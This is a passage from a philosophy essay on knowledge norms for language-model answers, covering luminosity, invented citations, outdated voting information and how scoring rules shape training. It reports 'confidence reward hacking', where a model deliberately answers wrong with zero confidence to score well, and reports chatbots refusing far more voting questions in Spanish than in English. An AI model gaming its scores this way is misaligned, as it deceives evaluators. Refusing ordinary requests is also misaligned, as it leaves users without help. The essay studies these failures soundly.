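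Suppose the agent has an internal signal that is present for 95 of the 100 sound conclusions and 45 of the 900 unsound ones. If it keeps only the conclusions with the signal, it scores 95 − 45 = 50. It does better than an agent that heeds every warning, even if it can't access the signal when assessing itself and judges all those conclusions unjustified. Agolli doesn't claim that any existing model works like this.

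### Right once and right every time

One way to test whether a model's answers are safe, in the sense that knowledge seems to require, is to ask the same question several times and then ask slight variations. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that each family has an original question and three variations that change its wording, objects or layout.

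Of the 18 models tested, the five best were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. When a model had to get all four questions in a family right on repeated tries, the same five averaged 85.8 percent. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 percent.

Some of this drop is to be expected, because a model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, will be right four times in a row only about 89 percent of the time. The questions also aren't typical of what people ask, since the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries. They also found that 73 percent of wrong answers came from errors of visual perception. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, lists the most common as misjudging a position, direction or path and miscounting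 objects. The results may therefore be weak evidence of how reliably the same models recall facts such as the date of a battle.

Suppose a model correctly says that four mugs have no steam, but gives a different number when it sees the same picture and question again. That is strong evidence that its first answer was unsafe, since the two cases are almost identical. Changing the picture or question can expose lucky guesses that repetition might miss. Weatherson's lucky guesser might get 193 plus 245 right every time, but he would soon get other sums wrong by guessing the same way.

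Still, failing a variation is weaker evidence than failing a repeat, because the variation may be harder. If someone having an eye test misreads one line, that doesn't show that she was guessing the larger letters on the line above. Similarly, a model may be able to count four mugs but not five that overlap. It may also have used a different method for the variation. Even on an exact repeat, one failure in a hundred tries may not mean that the model could *easily* have been wrong. Philosophers who deny that knowledge requires safety can also say that a model sometimes knows an answer it might easily have got wrong.

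Passing a whole family also doesn't prove that the model knew the answers, since a bad shortcut might work for all four questions. A model that answered "I don't know" to one question would fail the family, but its other answers wouldn't be unsafe as a result, because safety rules out only false beliefs in similar cases. So the exam measures how dependable a model's answers are, which is relevant to whether it knows them, but it doesn't measure whether the model can tell which of its answers to trust.

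### Borderline cases and confident errors

An example with invented numbers helps show which of these failures Williamson's argument explains. Suppose that for each question, a model has an internal signal between 0 and 100, and that it knows the answer if and only if the signal is at least 70. The model can read the signal only to within 5 points. When the signal is at 73, the model can tell only that the signal is between 68 and 78, so it can't rule out that the signal is at 69 and that it doesn't know the answer.

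| Signal | Does the model know the answer? | Can it tell whether it knows? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65 | No | Yes |
| 65 to just under 70 | No | No |
| 70 to just under 75 | Yes | No |
| 75 or above | Yes | Yes |

The band of borderline ignorance therefore runs from 65 to just under 75. If the model gets 1,000 questions with signals spread evenly from 0 to 100, about 100 fall in this band.

A bold model might answer whenever it can't rule out that it knows, which is when the signal is at least 65. It would answer 350 questions and break the knowledge norm on 50 of them. A cautious model might answer only when it can tell that it knows, which is when the signal is at least 75. It would answer 250 questions and never break the norm, but it would withhold 50 answers that it knew. It can't tell exactly when the signal reaches 75, but if it is never off by more than 5 points, it will still answer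 only when the signal is at least 70. Borderline ignorance therefore doesn't force a model to break the norm, though a model that avoids violations may withhold answers it knows.

The model might also face 30 questions for which its signal is around 95 but its answer is false, perhaps because its training data repeated a popular misconception. The cautious model would answer all of them and break the norm each time. Reading its signal to within 1 point instead of 5 would shrink the band of borderline ignorance from 100 questions to 20, but it wouldn't prevent these 30 confident errors. Raising its cutoff from 75 to 90 wouldn't prevent them either, and the model would withhold 150 right answers.

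Anti-luminosity explains only the failures inside the band. The confident errors are cases of misled ignorance, like Smith's false belief that he knew the way. Other failures occur because a model doesn't use a signal that it has. GPT-5-nano was far from a boundary when it answered questions with an average stated confidence of 51 percent under a rule that required at least 91. The open models in Theron's experiment usually stated at least 95 percent confidence when they made a mistake. Their internal signals may have been lower, but then the fault was in their reports. Claude Opus 4.1 often failed to notice concepts that Lindsey had injected even at the strength that worked best, so its failures usually weren't caused by a concept being only barely present.

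These are ordinary kinds of unreliability, and better training might greatly reduce them. None of the experiments measures the width of the band of borderline ignorance in a real model, but they give no reason to think it accounts for most of a model's errors.

### Why perfect access would not be enough

If a model had better access to its own states, the band would be narrower, and for some internal conditions it might disappear. Srinivasan concedes as much for creatures whose confidence jumps at exactly the right moment. A program that read its own signal exactly could always tell whether the signal was at least 70, so that condition could be luminous for it.

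It is unclear whether existing models have such abrupt changes in confidence. GPT-4o shifted gradually from abstaining to answering as its confidence rose, which is what Srinivasan would expect of people. But Agolli cites an earlier experiment by Kumaran and colleagues in which Gemma 3 12B had a sharp threshold. Below a certain level of confidence, it readily changed its answers when given contrary advice, and above that level it abruptly stopped. However, a sharp threshold makes a condition luminous only if the threshold is in the right place, and no internal threshold can always be in the right place for knowledge, because knowledge also depends on the world outside the model.

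Suppose a town has 60,000 inhabitants, and a model learns in training that it has more than 50,000. Nobody updates the model, and it can't look anything up. The town then loses a few people every day until 45,000 are left. Each day, someone asks the model about the town in exactly the same words. The model can read all its internal states perfectly, and they are the same every time. Each day it says that the town has more than 50,000 inhabitants, and that it knows this.

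At first the model knows that the town has more than 50,000 inhabitants, but by the end it doesn't, because the statement is false. So there is a last day on which the model knows this. The next day, it still believes that it knows, but it is wrong. Since the town hardly changes between the two days, the model's belief on the earlier day that it knows could easily have been false. On that day, the model therefore knows the answer without being in a position to know that it knows.

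Nothing inside the model changes, so this argument, unlike the one about Nadia, doesn't depend on an assumption about how closely beliefs track a fading memory. Even Berker accepts Williamson's argument when it is about the temperature outside, and a town's population is just as external. A model that knew the date could become less confident as its information aged, but it still couldn't time the change correctly, because the town might have shrunk faster or slower than it expected.

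When the population has fallen to 45,000, the model is well past the boundary and in the same position as Smith. Its internal states are identical to those of a second model whose town still has 60,000 inhabitants, so it can't tell from them that it no longer knows, however well it can read them. The second model may still be able to tell that it knows, because misled ignorance is asymmetric. If the first model had a search tool, it could look up the latest population figure and correct its answer, but it would then be gathering new evidence rather than telling whether it already knew.

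## Whether a model that asserts what it does not know is excused, exempt or in breach

A model that keeps giving an outdated population for a shrinking town breaks the knowledge norm, however well it can read its own internal states. If a person made this mistake, we would ask how she came to be ignorant before deciding whether she had an excuse. We can ask the same about four answers that a language model might give:

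- **The year of a battle.** A model says that the Battle of Lepanto took place in 1571. This is true, but the model's hold on the date is just too weak to count as knowledge.
- **The old deadline.** A state changed its voter registration deadline after the model's training ended. The model could search the web, but it gives the old deadline from memory.
- **The invented citation.** Someone asks for a source, and the model confidently gives the author, title and year of an article that doesn't exist.
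- **The altered web page.** A hacker changes the opening hours of a polling place on a county's official website. The model looks up the hours and repeats them.

Each answer breaks the knowledge norm if the norm applies to models at all. The norms derived from it give more varied results:

| Answer | Evidential secondary norm | Dispositional secondary norm | Tertiary norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of a battle | Complies on Williamson's version, but not on DeRose's | Little evidence either way | Breaks it, unless the model misread its own signal |
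| Old deadline | Breaks it | Evidence that the model breaks it | Breaks it |
| Invented citation | Depends on whether the model has evidence that it is guessing | Evidence that the model breaks it | Breaks it |
| Altered web page | Complies | No evidence that the model breaks it | Complies |

The dispositional secondary norm is about how a model generally behaves, so a single answer is at most evidence of whether the model complies with it.

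The model that repeats the altered web page has the best excuse. A careful speaker would have checked the county's website, and nothing on the page suggested that anyone had tampered with it. The model is in the same position as Robert, the collector who bought a doctored silver dollar.

This excuse doesn't cover every falsehood that a model finds online, because models can often tell that a source is unreliable. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Popular chatbots usually challenged false stories that foreign states had spread. The AI summaries at the top of search results did so less often, though still most of the time. A model that repeats such a story from a website with a long record of inventing news has not acted as a careful speaker would.

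The battle is a less clear case. In the earlier example, the model knows the answer only if its internal signal is at least 70. Suppose the signal is at 69 and the model reads it as 70. The reading may be off by 5 points either way, so, judging by that reading, there is about an even chance that the model knows the date. The model meets Williamson's version of the evidential norm, which requires only that it have no good evidence that it *doesn't* know. But it can't reasonably think that it knows, which DeRose requires. A speaker disposed to assert only what she knew would have said "1571, I think" or abstained.

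If the signal had been at 71 and the model had still read it as 70, the same answer would have complied with the knowledge norm but carried the same risk. The criticism therefore applies to the policy of answering whenever the chances are even, whether or not a particular answer breaks the norm. The policy does little harm in a pub quiz but could do a lot in a hospital. The model has a better excuse if it misreads the signal badly, say as 85, because it then has good evidence that it knows, and a careful speaker with the same reading would also have answered.

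The invented citation differs from an honest slip of memory because a scholar who gets a title slightly wrong is remembering a real article, while the model has produced a plausible author, title and year for an article that does not exist. One could describe the model's method more favorably as completing a citation in the most likely way, which often works for famous articles, but Bertrand could describe his wishful thinking about the traffic just as favorably. A speaker who wanted to cite only articles she knew of would look each one up, or cite only those she remembered well. Whether the model also breaks the evidential norm depends on whether it has any evidence that it is guessing, which is hard to determine when the only sign of doubt is deep inside the model.

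### When ignorance is culpable

Smith had no reason to suspect that Benefit Street was closed, but the model with the old deadline has good evidence that it doesn't know the current one, even though the deadline it remembers was once correct. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that registration deadlines, mail ballot procedures and polling places differ from place to place and change with every election cycle. A capable model would say the same if asked, and could add that its training ended some time ago.

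The model would lack an excuse even if the state had not changed the deadline. Its answer would then be true, like Jones's answer about the time, but only because the rules happened not to change. Unlike Jones, who had no reason to distrust his clock, the model had reason to distrust its memory.

Ignorance usually excuses only people who were not negligent in being ignorant. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, makes a similar point about control: a lack of control normally excuses wrongdoing if the person wasn't negligent. Whether someone was negligent depends on how likely she was to be wrong, how easily she could have found out and how much harm a mistake would do. Agolli gives a scoring rule that can combine these. Suppose that a correct report earns one point, a wrong one loses a point, and checking costs *c* points but always catches a mistake. If the answer has probability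 *q* of being right, an unchecked report scores 2*q* − 1 on average, and a checked one scores *q* − *c*. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

> 1 − *q* > *c*,

that is, when the chance of a mistake is greater than the cost of checking.

If *c* is 0.2, the model should check any answer that has more than a 20 percent chance of being wrong. But a voter who misses a deadline because of a wrong date loses much more than a voter gains from hearing the right date instead of "I don't know". If a wrong answer loses 10 points instead of one, the model should check whenever the chance of a mistake is above 2 percent. A web search takes seconds, so *c* is probably also much lower than 0.2.

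Small changes to the case affect what the model should have done. If it had no search tool, or the search failed, it could not have found the new deadline. It still should not have stated the old one flatly, because it could have said that the date might have changed and told the voter to ask the local election office. If it searched and found an outdated official page, it would have roughly the same excuse as in the altered-page case. If nothing in the conversation or its instructions gave today's date, it might not have been able to tell that an election cycle had passed, though it would still have had reason to wonder whether one had.

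### The October 2026 voting test

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on a test of seven AI products before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the test. The researchers asked the products common questions taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics were outdated or got a stated fact wrong. The researchers judged that 5.9 percent could mislead a voter, for example by causing her to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

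Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one in three answers to voting questions, compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for OpenAI's ChatGPT. The products refused, returned an error or gave no answer for 32 percent of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English. Refusals don't break the knowledge norm, although they don't help voters.

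Another test found errors at a similar rate. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, classed 6 percent of answers to general questions in English as inaccurate, another 6 percent as outdated and a further 16 percent as incomplete or unclear. Two answers from the model Muse Spark gave the wrong date for Election Day.

These figures don't show how many of the errors were like the old deadline case. The nonprofit's test collected about ten citations per answer across all its questions, so the products were often drawing on web pages rather than memory alone. A model might give an outdated answer because it didn't search, because it found an old page, or because it misread the right page. Only the first matches the deadline case exactly, and a model that found an old page may have an excuse.

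When a model states a wrong voting deadline, blame may fall on its developers, who can easily foresee such questions and decide what the model consults before answering. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5 percent of US conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting, and that most people wanted information, such as how to register. The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) describes the company's October announcement that Claude would use a database of official voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works.

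### Whether a model can assert anything

So far the model has had an excuse in some cases and not in others, as a person would, but only someone who could deserve blame needs an excuse. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, think this matters even for whether a model asserts anything. They argue that something can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the agents it interacts with can sanction it. They include the second requirement because they see assertion as a social practice governed by norms. A model that has only learned to continue text fails the first requirement. A model trained further for correctness may meet it, but they say it fails the second.

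If they are right, the four answers are not assertions and so cannot break the knowledge norm. The model would be less like Smith than like a signpost turned the wrong way, which can mislead people without asserting anything.

Users give bad answers a thumbs-down, and developers use such ratings in training, which makes similar answers less likely. That effect alone doesn't make the ratings a sanction, since a gardener who prunes a rosebush also changes how it will grow without holding it to account. *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a forum post, connects assertion with the speaker's willingness to stake her reputation. Claude has a reputation in one sense, since people may stop using it if it misleads them, but Anthropic bears the resulting losses.

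The requirement that an asserter be open to sanction is also questionable. A dying woman who names her killer makes an assertion, although nobody will be able to sanction her for it. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that she is the kind of agent that people can sanction, even if they have no opportunity to. They would then need to explain why an asserter must be that kind of agent if the opportunity to sanction her isn't required. One explanation is that she, unlike any existing model, learned to speak as someone who had to answer for what she said.

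Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. He uses "assertion" for the way people pass on knowledge when a conversation goes well. This requires cooperation, which in turn requires "discursive respect", a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. Anyone who receives this respect in a joint activity owes it in return, since otherwise she would be taking advantage of her partner's efforts.

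Almotahari then asks whether we owe this respect to language models. You owe a friend an explanation or an apology if you walk away while she is mid-sentence, but you owe a model nothing if you close the browser tab while it is still writing. He infers that models don't have discursive respect for us, because if they did, we would have to return it. So they can't cooperate in the required sense and can't assert. They may still pass on knowledge, but in the way a reliable clock or an animal's alarm call does.

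The inference seems hasty. We may owe a model nothing because we can't make it worse off, rather than because it fails to take our goals into account. Almotahari himself suggests that models lack a kind of vulnerability that people have, since disrespect can make a person feel small. But vulnerability explains why *we* should treat someone considerately, not why her considerate answers to us count as cooperation. A model that cannot suffer could still be disposed to find out what a voter needs and give her the right deadline.

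Almotahari also says that his sense of "assertion" is narrower than the everyday one. He accepts that very young children assert things in the everyday sense, although we manage uncooperative children rather than blame them. So even if his argument succeeds, some norm could still apply to what models and small children say. For example, a child who says "There's an apple" without looking does something worse than a child who says it after seeing a realistic fake, whether or not their remarks count as assertions in his sense.

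Löhr thinks that refusing to treat models as speakers has a serious drawback. He imagines a digital assistant that says a film starts at 8 pm. When the user complains that 8 pm was the time in Hong Kong and he is in Amsterdam, the assistant promises to be more careful. We have no words for such exchanges other than "statement", "complaint" and "promise", and these words imply that somebody has made a commitment.

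Löhr says that this creates a "speech act responsibility gap". A well-known example of a supposed responsibility gap involves an elevator that learns from a building's traffic. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this, so it may seem that nobody is responsible. Some philosophers deny that such cases leave a gap, because sometimes things just go wrong. Löhr thinks this answer is less convincing for speech, because a statement creates an obligation to a particular listener. If I tell you that the bank is open on Sunday, I owe it to you that this is true, and I owe you an apology or excuse if it isn't.

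One way to fill the gap is to treat the chatbot as a proxy that speaks for its owner, which Butlin and Viebahn also consider. This works reasonably well when an airline's chatbot states the airline's refund policy, but less well for a general-purpose model that answers millions of questions on every subject, since no one at the company has any view about most of the answers. Löhr rejects the proxy view because he thinks users can make sense of their conversations only by attributing the commitments to the chatbot itself. He concludes that either chatbots don't really speak or we should broaden our notion of responsibility to include them, and he prefers the second option.

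Even if users have to talk as if a chatbot had made a commitment, it may not have made one. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz 2025) shows how such a pretense could work. When a friend tells you to look for Orion's belt, you find the right stars without believing there is a hunter in the sky. Similarly, a user can treat a chatbot's output as a statement about the world and then decide whether to believe it. The pretense is useful as a way of finding out about something outside the pretense.

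Magnus and colleagues argue that the same pretense fails for apologies. In one example, a user told Copilot that a wrong answer had cost him $130, and Copilot replied that it was really sorry and understood how frustrating this could be. Someone who apologizes is supposed to accept responsibility, express regret and commit to doing better. They argue that a chatbot can do none of these things because it lacks the necessary first-person attitudes and moral agency. A user who pretends that the apology is real learns only something fictional about the chatbot and nothing about the world.

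Excuses are partly like apologies and partly like statements. "Sorry, I didn't know that" asks the listener not to resent the speaker, which is pointless if resentment was never appropriate. But an excuse also explains what went wrong, and the facts that would excuse a person are worth knowing even when nobody is to blame. If a model says it took the opening hours from the county's website, the voter learns that the website may be wrong and that she needn't distrust the model's other answers. If it says it gave the deadline from memory, she learns to check the other dates it has given her. Magnus and colleagues allow that even apologies could be informative in this way if a chatbot apologized more for graver mistakes and refused to apologize when it was right.

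### Defective answers with nobody to blame

If models can't deserve blame, they are exempt rather than excused. The hacker's interference would excuse a responsible speaker for giving the wrong opening hours. A model's exemption would cover both that error and the invented citation, so it can't be used to tell a careful model from a careless one.

In *Good Thinking*, Kearl (2022) defends a stronger kind of exemption, based on a lack of ability rather than a lack of moral capacities. He distinguishes performance errors, in which someone has a competence but fails to exercise it properly, from competence errors, in which someone has too little of it. Excuses apply to performance errors, but Kearl argues that someone without the competence is exempt from epistemic evaluation altogether, so their beliefs are neither justified nor unjustified.

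On this view, the model with the old deadline may have made a performance error, since it could have searched and didn't. The invented citation may be a competence error, if the model has no ability to tell a real article from a plausible one. Oddly, this means that a model that usually recognized invented citations would be open to criticism when it missed one, while a worse model that never recognized them would not be. This may be a reasonable view of how much to hold against each model, but someone who has spent an afternoon looking for the article will want to say that the citation was bad, whichever model produced it.

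Williamson thinks philosophers read "norm" too narrowly when they assume that norms apply only to responsible agents. Something is wrong with a spider's web that can't catch flies, although the web has not neglected a duty. He suggests that beliefs also have a biological function, which includes giving an animal truths to act on. A thirsty animal that believes there is a pool by the trees will go there, and if the belief is true, it will drink. A false belief can't serve this function, so it is defective even in an animal or small child that nobody would hold responsible. The same would be true of a false belief in a robot, if the robot had beliefs.

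A model's answers can be defective in a similar way. People ask for a deadline in order to act on it, so a wrong answer is defective whether or not the model asserts anything or could deserve blame. Butlin and Viebahn's first requirement is that an output's function is to describe the world. A model trained for correctness may produce such outputs, and that seems enough to make a false one defective. Only their second requirement, sanction, concerns holding the model to account.

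It is harder to say what gives a model's answers this function. Williamson warns that not every benefit a thing brings is its function. If a man gets rich by exhibiting his oddly shaped nose, making money is still not the nose's function, because it doesn't explain why he has a nose. But developers often train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people sometimes prefer a pleasing answer to a true one, so pleasing people may be part of why a model answers as it does. If function depended only on this history, a flattering falsehood might fulfill the answer's function.

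Williamson thinks biological functions are a more promising starting point for understanding belief than the intended functions of artifacts, because nobody designed human beliefs. Language models are artifacts, so their intended function may be a better guide. Developers offer them as a way to get information, and voters use them for that. If a clockmaker sets a clock ten minutes fast to please unpunctual customers, it still gives the wrong time to someone who needs to catch a train.

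This kind of norm doesn't settle whether an answer must be knowledge or only true. Williamson suggests that a belief system produces truths by producing knowledge when all goes well, but his argument about function assumes only that beliefs should be at least true. The wrong deadline and the invented citation are defective by either standard. If the old deadline had happened to still be correct, the answer would have served the voter well, and the defect would be easier to find in the model's habit of not checking than in the answer.

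### A doubt that never reaches the answer

Suppose researchers train a classifier on a model's internal states, and the classifier indicates that a citation the model is about to give is probably invented. The model gives the citation anyway, because the process that determines whether it answers doesn't respond to this signal. In one sense the model contained a warning, but it is less clear that it *had evidence* that it didn't know.

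Agolli discusses a related case that helps to answer this. An AI agent examines some software and reasons soundly to the correct conclusion that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. A highly reliable evaluator then warns that investigations like this one usually go wrong. The warning is misleading, but the agent accepts that its conclusion is probably unjustified. It still keeps the conclusion, because an internal signal indicates that the reasoning was sound. The part of the agent that assesses its own reasoning has no access to this signal. Philosophers use the term "epistemic akrasia" for believing something while judging the belief unjustified.

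Agolli denies that such an agent should give up the belief, though it seems obvious that it should, because a generally reliable self-assessment can be unreliable in exactly the cases where it would lead the agent to give up a belief. In his example of 1,000 conclusions, the agent scores 50 by keeping the 140 for which it has the signal. Suppose that its self-assessment relies on a different cue and is correct about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions. It still rejects 101 of the 140 that the agent keeps, and 57 of those 101 are well-founded, so giving up all 101 would lower the agent's score to 37.

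A conflict of this kind doesn't always reflect well on an agent. In Agolli's other example, an auditing agent sees two entries with the same identifier and concludes that someone paid an invoice twice, although identifiers in that ledger aren't unique. Its self-assessment correctly rejects the conclusion, but the agent keeps it anyway. Both agents have the same conflict, but only the auditing agent should give up its belief. Whether an agent should do so depends on whether its self-assessment or the process that produced the belief is better at detecting mistakes when the two disagree.

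Even the first agent shouldn't flatly assert everything it believes. In Agolli's example the ill-founded conclusions are also false, so 45 of the 140 that it keeps are false, and asserting them all would break the knowledge norm about a third of the time. Agolli says that a negative self-assessment can be a good reason to verify or qualify a report even when it isn't a good reason to give up the belief. Of the 140 conclusions, the agent assesses 39 positively and 101 negatively. Only 1 of the 39 is ill-founded, compared with 44 of the 101. If each check deducts 0.2 points, checking the 101 raises their score from 13 to 36.8, while checking the 39 would lower theirs from 37 to 30.2. The agent therefore does best by keeping all 140 beliefs and checking the 101 before it reports them.

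Agolli also asks whether the hidden signal is part of the agent's evidence. He thinks there is reason to include it if it represents whether steps in the reasoning succeeded and the agent already uses it to revise its conclusions. Excluding it only because it is unavailable to the self-assessment would require a further restriction on what counts as having evidence. But he adds that reliability acquired through training would not be enough on its own to make the signal part of the agent's evidence.

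The model doesn't use the signal about the citation in deciding what to say, so the signal lacks the feature that makes Agolli's case persuasive. If the model doesn't use the signal for anything else either, it is probably not part of the model's evidence. Similarly, if a person's blood contained signs of an illness that only a laboratory could detect, we wouldn't say that she ignored her evidence when she told a friend she was well. The model would then not break the evidential secondary norm merely by containing the signal.

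However, the signal may affect other things the model does. The model might give a lower confidence when someone asks about the citation, or be more likely to look it up later in the conversation. It would then resemble the father who says his son was at the library but searches the boy's room. The doubts are his because they guide his behavior, even though they don't affect what he says. If a model uses the signal in these ways, the case that it has the signal as evidence is much stronger, and it breaks the evidential norm when it gives the citation without hedging. The same applies to GPT-5-nano, which answered questions despite stating a confidence far below what the rules required.

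Researchers could tell these cases apart by experiment. For his own case, Agolli proposes changing the signal while leaving the evaluator's warning alone, to see whether the agent keeps different conclusions while its self-assessment stays the same. For the citation, researchers could strengthen or weaken the signal and see whether the model's stated confidence, searches or later reasoning change. If none of them do, the signal is evidence for the researchers but not for the model.

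That result would not give the model a good excuse. Jones has one because he responded well to his evidence, which a model that invents a citation has not done. The model is more like a smoke alarm whose sensor works but whose siren is disconnected. The alarm hasn't ignored a warning, and nobody would blame it, but it is defective, and since the sensor works, the part to repair is its connection to the siren.

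## Which norm to grade and train a model by

Developers repair models mostly by training. They score a model's answers and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Evaluators also score answers, in order to compare models. Both have to decide what earns a point. An answer could earn one for being true, for being something the model knows, or for being something the model had good reason to say. The three standards can disagree:

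| Answer to a voter | True? | Known? | Good reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right hours, from the county's website | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The wrong hours, from the county's website after a hacker altered it | No | No | Yes |
| The right hours, from the altered website, because the county has just switched to the same hours by coincidence | Yes | No | Yes |
| The right deadline, from memory, with no check on whether it had changed | Yes | No | No |
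| An invented citation | No | No | No |

Knowledge is the strictest standard, but evaluators can't measure it directly, so they have to judge it by truth, evidence or both.

### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

The simplest way to score answers for truth is to give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this encourages models to make things up. A wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know", so a model can only gain by guessing. They asked one model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave very little.

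In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put 4,326 short factual questions to two OpenAI models. o4-mini got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong, and abstained on the rest. Right-or-wrong marking puts o4-mini ahead, although it gave nearly four times as many false answers. If each wrong answer loses a point, o4-mini scores −56.2 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8.

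### The penalty rule

Kalai and colleagues propose that evaluators choose a confidence threshold *t* and state it in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *q*, its average score for answering is

> *q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

Since 1 − *t* is positive, answering beats abstaining exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. This is the rule that Wang and colleagues used, with their penalty λ equal to *t*/(1 − *t*). A threshold of 0 gives ordinary right-or-wrong marking. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The 2025 paper misprints the second of these as 2.)

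Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm a mistake would do, but that harm varies with the question and the user. Kalai and colleagues therefore think stating the threshold matters more than getting it exactly right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses a rescaled version of the rule, points out the rule's main limitation: it gives a model an incentive to answer only when its chance of being right is high enough, but doesn't ensure that the model can estimate that chance.

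Suppose that *t* is 0.75 and that a model has an 80 percent chance of being right on each of 100 questions. If it answers them all and gets 80 right and 20 wrong, its score is

> 80 × 1 − 20 × 3 = +20.

It would have scored 0 by abstaining every time.

### Penalties without blame

Suppose also that the model knows the 80 answers it gets right, and that its evidence is equally good for all 100. Each time it answers, there is an 80 percent probability that it knows, so on Williamson's view its evidence may be good enough. The 20 wrong answers then break the knowledge norm but comply with the evidential secondary norm, like Smith's directions to the closed street. Each wrong answer still loses 3 points, but the model is right to answer those questions because it can't tell them apart from the other 80, and answering all 100 earns more than answering none.

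A penalty of this kind doesn't imply blame. In some legal systems, a manufacturer has to pay for injuries from a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. This gives manufacturers a reason to make safer products. Similarly, a penalty for each false answer can train a model to answer only when it is likely enough to be right, even if a given false answer isn't the model's fault. Like Lasonen-Aarnio's comparison of feasible dispositions, the total score assesses a way of answering across many cases.

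Waiving the penalty when a model had good reason for its answer would hide overconfidence, even if it might seem fairer. Suppose a second model's internal signals also indicate an 80 percent chance of being right, but it gets only 70 answers right out of 100. Its score is 70 − 90 = −20, so it would have done better to abstain. Looked at one at a time, its mistakes may be indistinguishable from the first model's. An evaluator who excused both models' mistakes would give them +80 and +70, and training on those scores would not make the second model more cautious. So a derived norm can't replace the original in scoring either, because only a score that depends on the truth can show whether following the evidence leads to true answers.

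The penalty rule differs from the knowledge norm however high the threshold is. Suppose a lottery has a million tickets and one winner, and *t* is 0.99, so that a mistake loses 99 points. A model that flatly says of each ticket that it will lose scores 999,999 − 99 = 999,900. On the usual view of lotteries, the model doesn't know of any ticket that it will lose, so it breaks the knowledge norm with every assertion. A similar complaint applies to the 100 questions, since it is doubtful that a model with a 20 percent chance of error knows even the answers it gets right. If it doesn't, the rule rewards it for breaking the knowledge norm 100 times. A higher threshold would help in that case. So would credit for hedged answers such as "1571, I think". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories leave such answers out.

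### Right answers by luck

Scoring only truth gives Jones full marks for reading a stopped clock that happens to be right. The penalty rule at least discourages blind guessing. At a threshold of 0.75, a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, so a model that guesses among four options averages 25 − 225 = −200 points per 100 questions. But the rule still rewards a bad method that usually works. Suppose a model never checks whether voting deadlines have changed, and 90 of the 100 deadlines in a test have stayed the same. The model scores 90 − 30 = +60, and training on this score would strengthen its habit of not checking.

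Testing close variants can expose such a method. An evaluator could add more places that have recently changed their deadlines, or ask about the same place before and after a change. She could also score questions in families, as in Humanity's First Exam, and give the point only if the model gets every version right. Suppose that a family of four earns 1 point if all the answers are right and loses 3 if any is wrong. If the model's errors are independent, answering the whole family pays only when

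> *q*⁴ > 0.75,

which requires *q* to be above about 0.93. A model that is right 90 percent of the time would profit from answering the questions singly but would lose points on families. This brings the score closer to testing for safety, and so for knowledge, although a shortcut that works on every version would still pass.

Models can run a simple version of this test on themselves. In an experiment from the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers, but under right-or-wrong marking it lowered every model's score. Gemini 3 Pro's, for example, fell from 0.71 to 0.61 points per question. When the researchers stated a penalty of one point per mistake, the same method raised every model's score, Gemini's from 0.46 to 0.55. So a developer who wants a model to score well on ordinary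 tests has a reason to leave out a safeguard that makes false assertions rarer.

### Scoring confidence and reasons

Scoring answers only for truth also gives a hesitant mistake the same score as a confident one. *CalibraRL* (2026) gives this as a reason to score confidence too, since many of the wrong answers in its data had confidence above 80 percent. A model that states low confidence when its evidence is weak seems to follow the evidential secondary norm.

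The danger is that a model can do well on such a score without giving good answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is wrong every time, and states 0 percent confidence every time, has no calibration error at all. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, show how training could push a model in this direction. One standard measure, the Brier score, takes away (1 − *c*)² points for a right answer and *c*² for a wrong one, where *c* is the stated confidence. Suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of being right. Its best policy, if it answers sincerely, is to state 60 percent confidence, for an average score of

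> −(0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6²) = −0.24.

But if the model deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0 percent confidence, it loses nothing, because its stated confidence is perfectly accurate even though its answer is useless. Tan and colleagues call this "confidence reward hacking", and found in experiments that it can arise on realistic sets of questions.

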